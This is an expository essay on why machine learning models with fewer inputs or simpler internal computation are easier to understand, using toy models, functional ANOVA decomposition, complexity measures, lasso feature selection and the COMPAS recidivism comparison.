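# Inputs, internal computation and outputs: why machine learning models with fewer inputs or simpler computation are easier to understand

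## The three parts of a model and what it means to understand one

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. A lender's model takes facts about an applicant and returns a credit score. An image classifier takes the brightness of thousands of pixels and returns a label such as "cat", and a language model takes text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Some of these functions are short enough to write on an index card. Others involve so many steps that the engineers who built them cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Interpretability is the field of research that studies this difference, and a useful first step is to divide a model into its inputs, its internal computation and its outputs. Models are commonly thought to be easier to understand when they have fewer inputs or simpler internal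 computation, though how far this is true depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

A trained model can be written as y = f(x; w). The inputs, x, are the list of quantities the model receives. Each is called an input feature, or "input" for short, and might be an age, a pixel, or a token (the word or word fragment that a language model uses as its unit of text). The parameters, w, also called weights, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The output, y, is a number, a class, or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next token. The internal computation, or the middle, is everything that happens between receiving x and returning y, and f and w together determine it.

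*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) describes the internal computation of a neural network for non-specialists. The network's nodes are arranged in layers. Each node takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the node's activation, goes on to the next layer. The weights are the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time. A network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights. A model is a black box to anyone who can see only its input x and output y.

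No single person seems to have invented the three-part division. The textbook chapter *Thinking About Models* offers inputs and outputs as one way to think about any model. The closest match to the full division is in Lipton's (2018) essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which lists the parts of a model as "input, parameter, and calculation". This list divides internal computation into parameters and calculations, and leaves out the output.

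### A model small enough to write out

Take an invented lender who puts three yes/no questions to each applicant. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. Let b be 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, and c be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The model computes

score = 2a + b − c

and approves the loan if the score is at least 2. The inputs are a, b and c. The parameters are the weights 2, 1 and −1, plus the cutoff of 2. The score is an intermediate value, the counterpart of an activation, and the output is the decision. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

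| a (income) | b (repaid) | c (missed) | score | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |

The same model also fits in one sentence: approve anyone with a steady income, unless they have missed a payment and never repaid a loan.

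The table, the formula and the sentence all describe the same function, but they are useful for different things. With the table, a clerk can look up any applicant without doing arithmetic, but has to search for the pattern. The formula takes a little arithmetic but makes the pattern easy to derive. For example, it shows that without a steady income the score never gets above 1, so nothing else on the form can get the application approved.

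The formula also includes the weights, which can't be worked out from the table of decisions. A lender who used 3a + b − c with a cutoff of 3 would make the same eight decisions, so an outsider who tried every kind of applicant still wouldn't know which weights the lender used. Sullivan makes a similar point with two computer programs for the factorial function, one iterative and one recursive, which go through different steps but always give the same answer. For a three-input model, not knowing the weights hardly matters, because the table already gives a full account of what the model does. But the table doubles in length with every yes/no input added, and for most real models it would be too long to write out or read. Understanding those models requires looking at their internal computation or finding a shorter description of what the whole model does.

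### Where one part ends and the next begins

The boundaries between the parts are partly a matter of choice. For example, a person or program had to reduce the applicant's payment history to c, the 0 or 1 that records whether they missed a payment. If c counts as an input, the model has three inputs. If the program that produces c counts as part of the model, the input is a payment history with perhaps hundreds of entries, and the internal computation includes that program. Engineers call a quantity like c an engineered feature, and such features are common in real systems. Lipton mentions the credit models of the American company FICO, whose inputs include the average age of a person's accounts and the debt ratio, both already sorted into bins. In the medical network that Sullivan discusses, other software first picks out the clinically relevant traits from patient records and rescales them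 to lie between zero and one. The claim that a model has only three inputs is therefore weaker than it sounds unless we know how much processing went into producing them.

Where the model's output begins is also a choice. Lipton describes the usual arrangement, in which a model returns a prediction and a separate decision rule acts on it. A spam filter, for example, discards a message once the predicted probability of spam passes some threshold. Under this division, the lender's model outputs the score, and the lender then applies the cutoff of 2 as a separate rule. We could equally treat the cutoff as the last step of the internal computation and the decision as the output.

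Moving the border so that the output is the decision instead of the score introduces interactions into a model that had none. Statisticians use "interaction" for a part of the output that depends on a combination of inputs and is not the sum of their separate effects. If the output is the score, a missed payment always lowers it by 1, whatever the other answers are. If the output is the decision, a missed payment changes it only for applicants who have a steady income and no repaid loan, so the effect of c depends on a and b.

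The training data and the procedure that used it to find w lie outside all three parts. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains that an algorithm trains a model, and the model then produces predictions. Someone who knows that image networks tend to learn edge detectors in their lowest layers knows something about how such networks learn, but not what a particular trained network does with a particular photograph. The trained model doesn't need the training data to run, so the lender could destroy every old loan file and still use the formula.

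### What a person would have to be able to do

Researchers often call a model "interpretable" without saying what they mean, and Lipton wrote his essay largely to complain about this. He distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which may help a user without providing that understanding. He then divides transparency into kinds according to what the person understands.

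A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs x and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output y. The lender's model easily meets this test. Lipton notes that a large model may need little work for one prediction. For example, a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, may have a vast number of branches while any one case follows a single short path through them. He also concludes that no type of model is simulatable merely because of its type, since human capacity is limited and any sensible reading of "reasonable time" will vary by a few orders of magnitude at most. A weighted sum with enough terms, or a long enough list of rules, is less transparent than a small neural network.

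(There is an ambiguity here that Lipton does not settle. He speaks both of stepping through the calculations and of contemplating the entire model at once, and these are different feats. Molnar's chapter takes the stricter line and doubts that anybody can really picture a weighted sum of five inputs. Yet anybody can work one out on paper. The chapter cites no experiment on the matter.)

Decomposability concerns a model's inputs and internal computation. Each input, parameter and step should have a meaning that a person can put into words. In the lender's model, the weight of 2 on a means that a steady income counts twice as much as a repaid loan. A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered is not decomposable, however short its formula. Even when every piece has a meaning, Lipton warns against trusting it too far, because the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs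 are present. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because frail people get the vaccine more often, so without those inputs vaccination partly stands in for frailty.

Algorithmic transparency is an understanding of the learning procedure that produced w, not of any of the model's three parts. Mathematicians can prove that training a weighted sum arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton wrote in 2018 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem. Someone could fully understand the learning procedure and still be unable to say anything about a given trained model. A reader can also understand the lender's formula perfectly without knowing where the weights came from.

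### The puzzle of nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, a widely used method, fits this scheme badly. It stores past cases, each with its correct label. To classify a new case, it measures the distance to every stored case, picks the k closest (k is usually a small odd number) and returns the label that most of them have. This procedure is simple and involves almost no learning, but the model has no short list of weights. The entire dataset takes the place of w in y = f(x; w), so the training data, which the scheme treats as outside the model, are part of it here.

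A nearest-neighbour model bases each prediction on similar cases, which helps a person understand the prediction only if they can take in those cases. A doctor can look at the three past patients who decided a diagnosis and judge whether the comparison is fair. Many people consider such models easy to understand, and *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) contrasts their interpretable predictions with the opacity of neural networks. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call this view "overly simplistic". When each case has hundreds or thousands of features, with no indication of which ones matter, the neighbours themselves may be too complicated to read.

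They propose to explain the classification through its features instead. A sufficient reason is a set of features which, held at their present values, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. In the lender's model, "no steady income" is a sufficient reason for a refusal. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different output. In one of their examples, a classifier that gives each handwritten digit the label of its single nearest neighbour correctly labels an image as a 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the label to a 9.

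One of their main results is that the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to compute, which means that no known algorithm finds it for every dataset in a time that stays manageable as features are added. This applies to the worst case, and in their own trials with k = 1, standard solvers handled hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases in under two minutes. Still, it can be computationally hard to determine which features settled an output, even when the procedure that produced it is one a child could follow on a small scale.

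The lender's table helps explain the puzzle. If the model stores all eight rows and k is 1, each applicant's nearest neighbour is the applicant's own row, so the model is the same as the table. If some rows are missing, the model is a table with gaps and a rule for filling them. With three inputs and eight rows, such a model is very easy to understand. With 10,000 stored images of 784 pixels each, one prediction takes nearly eight million pixel comparisons, too many to simulate by hand. The recipe f is still simple, but w contains millions of parameters. A person who understands only the recipe has something close to algorithmic transparency, but is still far from simulatability.

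### Understanding the model and understanding the world

So far "understanding" has meant understanding the model, but scientists usually want to understand what the model is about, such as the weather or a disease. Sullivan argues that this largely does not require understanding the model itself. In her view, the limit on understanding the world is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

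Her first example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which everyone understands. Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board became segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. His rule is clear, but it could not establish whether actual cities became segregated that way. Evidence on how people choose where to live came about twenty years later, and it was limited.

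Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. The first finds melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of some 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems, in part by tracking proxies such as a doctor's earlier decision to order a test. It gives less insight into why people fall ill. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but by their own account it picked up on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures. It explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation, although with five photographs per person it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Sullivan argues that something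 other than opacity must explain why the three networks differ in how much understanding they provide.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because opacity is the same in all three cases. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) addresses this gap. To understand why a storm occurred, a person needs an explanation of it, for instance one that names a law or a cause. A conventional weather simulation provides one because its builders put in the laws of fluid motion. A trained network might also contain an explanation, but a scientist who knows only how to train and run it can't tell whether it does, and can say only that the weather behaves as the function f describes. To learn more, somebody has to find out what the middle of the network does, so understanding the model is again a step towards understanding the world.

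Sullivan acknowledges that hidden details of a computation can stop people from understanding how the model works, and she expects little understanding of the world either if everything but the inputs and outputs is hidden. An applicant who asks why the lender turned them down is asking about f. They could find the answer if f were a short formula with three inputs, but not from better evidence on what makes borrowers default.

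## Why the number of inputs and their interactions set the difficulty

The lender's table has eight rows because three yes/no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 possible sets of answers. With n such questions the table has 2^n rows. Ten questions make 1,024 rows, which a person could read in an afternoon. Thirty questions make 1,073,741,824 rows, which would take 34 years to read at one row a second.

The number of possible models grows much faster than the number of rows. A yes-or-no model can have either output in each row, so n inputs allow 2^(2^n) different functions. Three inputs allow 256, and the lender's model is one of them. Five allow about 4.3 billion, and for ten the number has 309 digits.

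Most of these functions have no short description. Written in 0s and 1s, the full table of a ten-input function takes 1,024 digits, one for each row. Whatever binary code people use for descriptions, fewer than one function in a thousand can have one more than ten digits shorter than its table, because there are too few strings that short. Anyone who understands a ten-input model without memorising the table is therefore relying on some regularity that most functions lack. The lender's formula is so regular that a version with thirty questions would need only 31 numbers, thirty weights and a cutoff, instead of a table with about a billion rows. Adding inputs makes the table larger, but people don't need the table if the internal computation is simple enough.

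### Getting past the curse of dimensionality

Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It usually comes up as a problem for learning, since no dataset can cover so many cases. Chris Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* treats it as a problem for understanding too. Olah, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, asks how a person can understand a function over such a large space without spending an exponential amount of time. He thinks every approach to interpretability has to overcome this problem somehow, and he mentions three ways to do it.

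Researchers can study toy networks with so few inputs that a person can understand the whole function. They can also study how a network behaves around a single input. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of one photograph that most affect the network's output. This takes far less work than studying every possible photograph, but the result holds only for similar inputs. If an applicant answers "no" to all three of the lender's questions, the answer about income is the only one that would alter the decision if it changed. For some other applicants, a missed payment would alter it too.

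Olah's approach is to read the network's parameters. A programmer can understand how a program behaves over a huge range of inputs by reading its code, because the code doesn't get exponentially longer with the number of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description of everything it does. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah points out that compiled operating systems are very large too, and engineers often manage to understand those eventually. He doesn't expect short answers, and thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

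He also points out that a weight means nothing until the reader knows what the activations on either side of it represent, just as "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Those activations form a long list of numbers, so the curse of dimensionality applies to them too. Studying the parameters avoids it only if somebody can split the activations into pieces that make sense separately.

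An obvious objection is that nobody needs to understand the whole input space, because most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera will ever record. Olah once held this view himself. He now thinks that real photographs still vary in too many ways, since any object can enter the picture from any side. That seems right for images and text, but tables of facts can be much tamer. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, analysed a classifier trained on a well-known dataset of mushrooms. Its 22 inputs allow about 10^14 combinations, but the dataset has only 8,124 rows. A sum of separate effects, one for each input, reproduced the classifier's output on those rows almost perfectly with 86 coefficients. (Nothing guarantees that the sum would also match the classifier on combinations that no mushroom in the dataset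 has.)

A compact description can also be hard to get answers from. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them, such as why a model gave a particular output. Under standard assumptions, these questions are strictly easier for a certain kind of decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions whose branches can rejoin, than for multilayer neural networks. Both have finite descriptions, so the form of the description matters as well as its length. The measure is coarse, though. Standard complexity classes could not separate shallow networks from deep ones, and the paper does not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

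### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

An additive model shows most clearly how a simple middle can cancel the growth. Its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f10(x10)

If each of the ten inputs can take a hundred values, the table has 10^20 rows, but ten curves describe the model completely. Changing x1 has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so a reader can study the curve for x1 by itself.

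If pairs of inputs interact, the reader also needs a surface or heat map for each interacting pair. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, and interactions among three inputs are hard to draw at all. A function that uses every combination has 2^10 = 1,024 components, counting the constant f0, so the number of components again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, argue that people can grasp a function as a whole only if it is made of low-dimensional parts. Their example is a model that adds up two decision trees, one using inputs 1 and 2 and the other using inputs 3, 4 and 5. Splitting the model into components takes 31 averaging calculations, or ten if the calculation uses this structure.

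Anyone can write any function as a sum of components if the sum may include every combination of inputs, but there are endless ways to do it. *Functional Decomposition*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives a silly example in which the "main effect" of an input includes the number of shoes the reader owns. The decomposition still sums to the function because the highest-order interaction absorbs whatever is left over. Serious decompositions can have the same problem. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, warn that analysts can move effects between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction, so two descriptions that seem to contradict each other may describe the same function.

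Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") removes this freedom with a fixed rule. The component for a set of inputs is the average output with those inputs held fixed, minus all the components for smaller sets within it. In symbols,

f_S = E[f | x_S] − Σ f_V, summed over every V that is a proper subset of S

where E is the average over the remaining inputs. The calculation starts from the constant and works upwards.

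In the example f = x1 + x2·x3, each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of f over the eight cases is 0.75, which is the constant f0. The average is 1.25 when x1 is 1 and 0.25 when x1 is 0, so the main effect of x1 is +0.5 or −0.5, respectively. The average is 1 when x2 is 1 and 0.5 when x2 is 0, so the main effect of x2 is +0.25 or −0.25. The averages and main effects for x3 are the same as for x2.

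The interaction between x2 and x3 is the average output over x1 with x2 and x3 held fixed, minus the constant and the two main effects. When x2 and x3 are both 1, this is 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 when both are 0, and −0.25 when they differ. The other two pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction are zero.

| component | values | variance | share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
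| x1 alone | ±0.5 | 0.25 | 4/7 |
| x2 alone | ±0.25 | 0.0625 | 1/7 |
| x3 alone | ±0.25 | 0.0625 | 1/7 |
| x2 with x3 | ±0.25 | 0.0625 | 1/7 |
| total | | 0.4375 | 1 |

When the inputs are independent, these components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Interaction accounts for one seventh of that variance and main effects for the rest.

x2 has an effect of its own on average, even though x2 and x3 appear in the formula only as a product. Switching x2 from 0 to 1 never lowers the output and raises it in half the cases. The textbook chapter makes the same point about the product of two positive numbers, where raising either one always raises the result.

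The split also depends on how common the different input values are. For x2·x3 by itself, interaction makes up a third of the variance when each input equals 1 half the time, 82% when each equals 1 only 10% of the time, and 5% when each equals 1 90% of the time. So how much a model's inputs interact, in this sense, depends on the cases it is used on as well as its formula.

### Three measures of complexity

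A full list of components is usually too long to compute, let alone read. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) summarizes the components in three numbers, which a program can estimate for any model by changing its inputs and recording its outputs.

The number of features used, NF, is the number of inputs that affect a model's predictions. For each input, the program samples rows of data, replaces the input's value with a different value from another row, and counts the input if any prediction changes. This method can miss an input that rarely affects predictions. In a test on decision trees for house prices, the count was off by 0.28 on average with ten rows per input and exact with 500.

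Interaction strength, IAS, is the share of the output's variation that main effects fail to reproduce:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − m(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f0)²

Here m(x) is the constant plus all the main effects, and the sums run over the rows of data. Molnar and colleagues find the main effects with accumulated local effects, a method that moves one input in small steps and adds up the average changes in the output. With independent inputs, this gives the same main effects as functional ANOVA, so x1 + x2·x3 has an IAS of 1/7. The lender's score, 2a + b − c, is additive, so its IAS is 0. If the output is instead the decision to approve or refuse, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the IAS is 4/15, or about 0.27.

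Main effect complexity, MEC, measures how bent the curves are. The program approximates each input's curve with straight segments, adding segments until they capture 95% of the curve's variance or it reaches a set maximum. It then counts the intercepts and non-zero slopes, leaving out the first intercept, so a straight line scores 1. The overall figure is an average in which inputs with larger effects count for more:

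MEC = Σ V_j · MEC_j / Σ V_j

where V_j is the variance of input j's main effect. For x1 + x2·x3, NF is 3 and MEC is 1.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to several kinds of model on four datasets. On bicycle rentals, even a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that can represent strong interactions) had an IAS of only 0.06, so the function it learned was close to additive. On data about superconductors, the forest's IAS was 0.25, and its mean squared error was about half that of the best model without interactions. In predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine had the same error as the forest, 4.6, but learned a simpler function, with an IAS of 0.12 compared with the forest's 0.30 and main effects that were straight lines.

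Low interaction matters in practice because people often inspect a model by plotting the average effect of each input. The higher the IAS, the less accurately such a plot describes individual cases, and the same input may even raise the prediction in some cases and lower it in others.

### Strong interactions that are easy to state

A high IAS doesn't always mean that a model is hard to understand. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated data from the rule

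y = 3·x1 − 6·x2 + 12·x2·[x3 ≥ 0]

plus some noise, with each input spread evenly between −1 and 1. The bracket equals 1 when x3 is zero or more and 0 otherwise. They trained a random forest on 1,000 such examples and plotted the average effect of x2, which came out almost flat, as if x2 hardly mattered. In fact, x2 has a slope of 6 when x3 is at least zero and −6 when it is negative, and the two cancel in the average. Without the noise, the rule has an IAS of 0.8. Yet one sentence describes the interaction completely, and the plots make sense as soon as someone draws separate curves for the two ranges of x3.

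Ferrere and colleagues trained a neural network to classify five-card poker hands from the rank and suit of each card. Main effects accounted for 0.3% of the variance in its output, as expected, since one card gives very little information about whether the hand contains a pair. By this measure the function is almost entirely interaction, but the rules for ranking poker hands are short enough to print on a single card, and children learn them.

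IAS measures how far a function is from a sum, but people understand many functions that aren't sums. Consider a model with thirty yes/no inputs that returns "yes" if an odd number of them are "yes". If all combinations of inputs are equally common, every main effect is zero, and so is every interaction among fewer than thirty inputs. The IAS is 1, the highest value possible for this kind of data, yet anyone who can count can work out the model's output. The model is easy to understand because its internal computation is a short procedure, which decomposing the function into components cannot reveal.

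Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and that short decision trees can get high scores. In their superconductor results, a tree that used three inputs and tested at most two conditions for any one case had an IAS of 0.22, nearly as high as that of the forest, which had 81 inputs. They also point out that IAS combines all interactions into one score, so it can't distinguish one strongly interacting pair from interactions among many inputs.

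Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, instead count interacting pairs as a share of the p(p − 1)/2 pairs that p inputs can form. In x1 + x2·x3, one pair out of three interacts. They replace the measure of how much the curves bend with the share of inputs whose effect sometimes goes up and sometimes down. Readers learn more from their count about where the interactions are, but less about how much they matter. They also caution that a model with low values on all their measures can still be complex.

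### When inputs are correlated

The arithmetic for x1 + x2·x3 assumed that the inputs were independent. Suppose instead that x2 and x3 always have the same value. Then x2·x3 equals both x2 and x3, so x1 + x2 and x1 + x3 both give the right output in every case that occurs. Neither formula contains an interaction, and those cases give no basis for choosing which of the two inputs should get the credit. Ferrere and colleagues call this an arbitrary "attribution choice".

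Real inputs seldom match so perfectly, but weaker correlations also cause problems. Estimating one input's effect by averaging over the others as if they were independent of it creates cases that hardly exist, such as two-year-olds with mortgages. The model had little or no training data for these cases, so the average may include nonsensical outputs. The alternative is to average only over realistic cases, but this mixes the effects of correlated inputs, and an input that the model never uses can appear to have an effect. Molnar, König and colleagues explain that the first approach is informative about the model's mechanism and the second about associations in the data. Someone who wants to understand the internal computation therefore has reason to prefer the first, even though it includes unrealistic cases.

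Statisticians have extended functional ANOVA to correlated inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that the components are then no longer all uncorrelated with one another, and that the usual averaging formula no longer isolates pure interactions. Ferrere and colleagues found an exact formula for inputs that take a limited number of values, even correlated ones. But if some combinations of values never occur, several decompositions can fit equally well, so they choose one that uses main effects wherever these suffice. They think this ambiguity comes from the data and that no better method would remove it.

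Giving each input a single score can also hide the fact that an input matters. SHAP, a method for explaining individual predictions, gives each input a score that combines its main effect with an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Hiabu and colleagues apply it to the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with both inputs scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its score is zero, even though lowering x1 by 1 would raise the output by 0.4. The same cancellation can happen with independent inputs, though at different input values, because the score merges two components that a reader would need to see separately.

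### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can hold about seven "chunks" in short-term memory. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a single unit, such as a familiar word. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks.

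A person may still be able to understand a model with more than about four inputs, because the limit is on what they can hold in mind at one moment, and much of understanding a model can happen one piece at a time. A clerk working out a score from thirty questions needs to keep track of only the running total and the next weight, and can write the total down. Someone reading an additive model with ten curves can look at them one after another.

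The limit probably matters more for interactions. If the effect of one input depends on four others and no simpler rule describes how, the reader has to consider all five together. The number of inputs is still only a rough guide to difficulty, because people can learn to treat several inputs as one chunk. For example, an experienced poker player recognizes a full house as a single pattern, even though it depends on the ranks of five cards.

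## Ways to reduce the inputs, and what is lost

People often remove inputs for reasons other than making a model easier to understand. Every input costs money to collect, and a model with too many inputs may learn patterns that occur only in its training data. What is lost depends on the method. A builder can delete inputs, combine many into a few new ones, or keep them all but let each step of the computation use only a few. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and look for the few inputs that determine a particular prediction.

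### Choosing which inputs to keep

In a weighted sum, dropping an input means setting its weight to zero. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data, and it almost never makes one exactly zero. Best subset selection does the same under a limit: at most k weights may differ from zero. The lasso has no such limit and adds a penalty instead. It minimises

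½ · (mean squared error) + λ · Σ |β_j|

where β_j is the weight on input j and λ is a number that the builder chooses.

Suppose there are four inputs, uncorrelated with one another and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In this case each weight can be worked out separately. The lasso moves every least-squares weight towards zero by λ and stops if it gets there. With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, the results are:

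| input | least squares | lasso | best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| x2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on x3 ends up at exactly zero because raising it from zero would lower the error term by at most 0.4 per unit, while the penalty would rise by 0.5 per unit. A penalty on the squares of the weights would not have this effect, since very small weights would add almost nothing to it.

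All four inputs together explain 9 + 1.44 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 10.61 units of variance. Best subset loses 0.17 of that and the lasso 0.67, mostly by shrinking the two weights it keeps. These losses are measured on the training data. Weights estimated from noisy data partly reflect the noise, so shrinking them can improve predictions on new data. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) ran simulations with 10 to 1,000 inputs. The lasso generally predicted better when there was a lot of noise, and best subset when there was little. In their experience, a model of noisy observational data typically explains about 20% of the variance, which favours the lasso.

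The lasso also kept many more inputs, which makes the model harder to understand. A λ large enough to remove the useless inputs shrinks the weights of the useful ones too much, so tuning for accuracy leads to a smaller λ and a longer list of inputs. Hastie and colleagues recommend a variant, the relaxed lasso, which lets the lasso choose the inputs and then moves their weights part or all of the way back to the least-squares values. In the table, moving them all the way back gives weights of 3.0 and −1.2, the same as best subset. The relaxed lasso predicted about as well as the best of the other methods in nearly every setting, and it kept about as few inputs as best subset except when the noise was high.

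When inputs are uncorrelated, best subset keeps the k inputs with the largest weights. When they are correlated, the value of each depends on which others are in the model, and the problem becomes NP-hard. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 inputs out of 100. In one run a modern solver returned the best eight in about three minutes, but for most problems of this size it took an hour or more to finish. The lasso took less than a hundredth of a second to fit models for a hundred values of λ. Forward stepwise selection, which repeatedly adds the input that most improves the fit, was also fast and predicted about as well as best subset.

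These comparisons score the methods only on how well they predict. Someone who wants to know which inputs matter needs a method that picks the right ones, and Hastie and colleagues point out that scoring the methods on how well they do this could give different results.

### Two inputs against 137

The best-known example of a model with very few inputs comes from American criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its input as 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and its output as a score from 1 to 10. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with a logistic regression, which uses a curve to convert a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Their smallest version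 had two inputs, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

The researchers used records from Broward County, Florida. A defendant counted as a recidivist if they committed a misdemeanour or felony within two years of their last arrest, according to Dartmouth's own account, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They also paid 400 people online to judge 1,000 of the defendants from short descriptions giving seven facts about sex, age and criminal history. Each person judged 50 defendants and learned after each answer whether it was right.

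Individual participants were right 62.1% of the time on average. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* reports that pooling the answers for each defendant raised this to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same cases. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives 66.6% for a logistic regression with the seven inputs and 65.4% for COMPAS, and adds that the two-input version was almost identical to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. Farid told Route Fifty (2018), in *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, that more complicated algorithms never improved on the two-input version. This suggests that the data limited accuracy, though it only covers the inputs and algorithms the two researchers tried.

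The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It claimed that the risk score has only six inputs and that the other questions assess what help a defendant needs. It also objected that Dressel and Farid probably developed and tested their two-input model on the same data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. It added that, in any case, matching the pooled judgement of a crowd is a sign that COMPAS works.

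The overfitting objection seems weak, because a model with two weights and a constant can memorise little of what equivant itself calls a "large data sample". The objection about the number of inputs is harder for outsiders to settle. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) still describes COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables. If the six inputs are scales that a program computes from many answers, both counts could be right, depending on whether that program is considered part of the model. Dressel and Farid replied, in an email that the AI Incident Database quotes, that two inputs do as well as COMPAS however many it has. That answers the question about accuracy, but a contrast between 2 and 6 inputs would be much less striking than one between 2 and 137.

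Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression of their own. They then tried three other datasets, in which people did worse than the algorithms, especially without feedback after each answer. In one, only 11% of defendants were rearrested, for violent crimes. COMPAS was right 89% of the time there and people 60% without feedback, since they kept overestimating the risk. (Predicting that nobody would be rearrested also scores about 89%.)

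Two of Lin and colleagues' datasets held ten further facts about each person, such as education, work and drug use. Adding these to a logistic regression barely changed its accuracy but improved its ranking of people by risk, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist. Accuracy barely changed because few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes/no prediction was nearly always "no", with or without the extra facts. A judge who needs only that prediction loses almost nothing by dropping the ten inputs, but an agency deciding whom to supervise gets a less accurate ranking. The evidence that two inputs match COMPAS therefore applies mainly to yes/no predictions in one county where about half of the defendants reoffended.

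Short lists of inputs are also easier to check for errors, an advantage that accuracy on clean data does not measure. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* points out that people enter the answers to long questionnaires by hand, and that typing errors and missing answers are common. A defendant can check two numbers much more easily than 137.

### Where a dropped input goes

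Deleting an input does not necessarily delete its influence. Suppose the true relationship is y = β1·x1 + β2·x2, with both inputs rescaled as before and a correlation of ρ between them. A least-squares model that has only x1 will give it the weight

β1 + ρ·β2

With weights of 3.0 on x1 and −1.2 on x2, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs, the shorter model's weight on x1 is 2.4. If x1 has no effect of its own (β1 = 0), that weight is −0.6. The shorter model then appears to depend on x1 itself, but x1 is only a stand-in for x2, and a reader cannot tell this from the formula.

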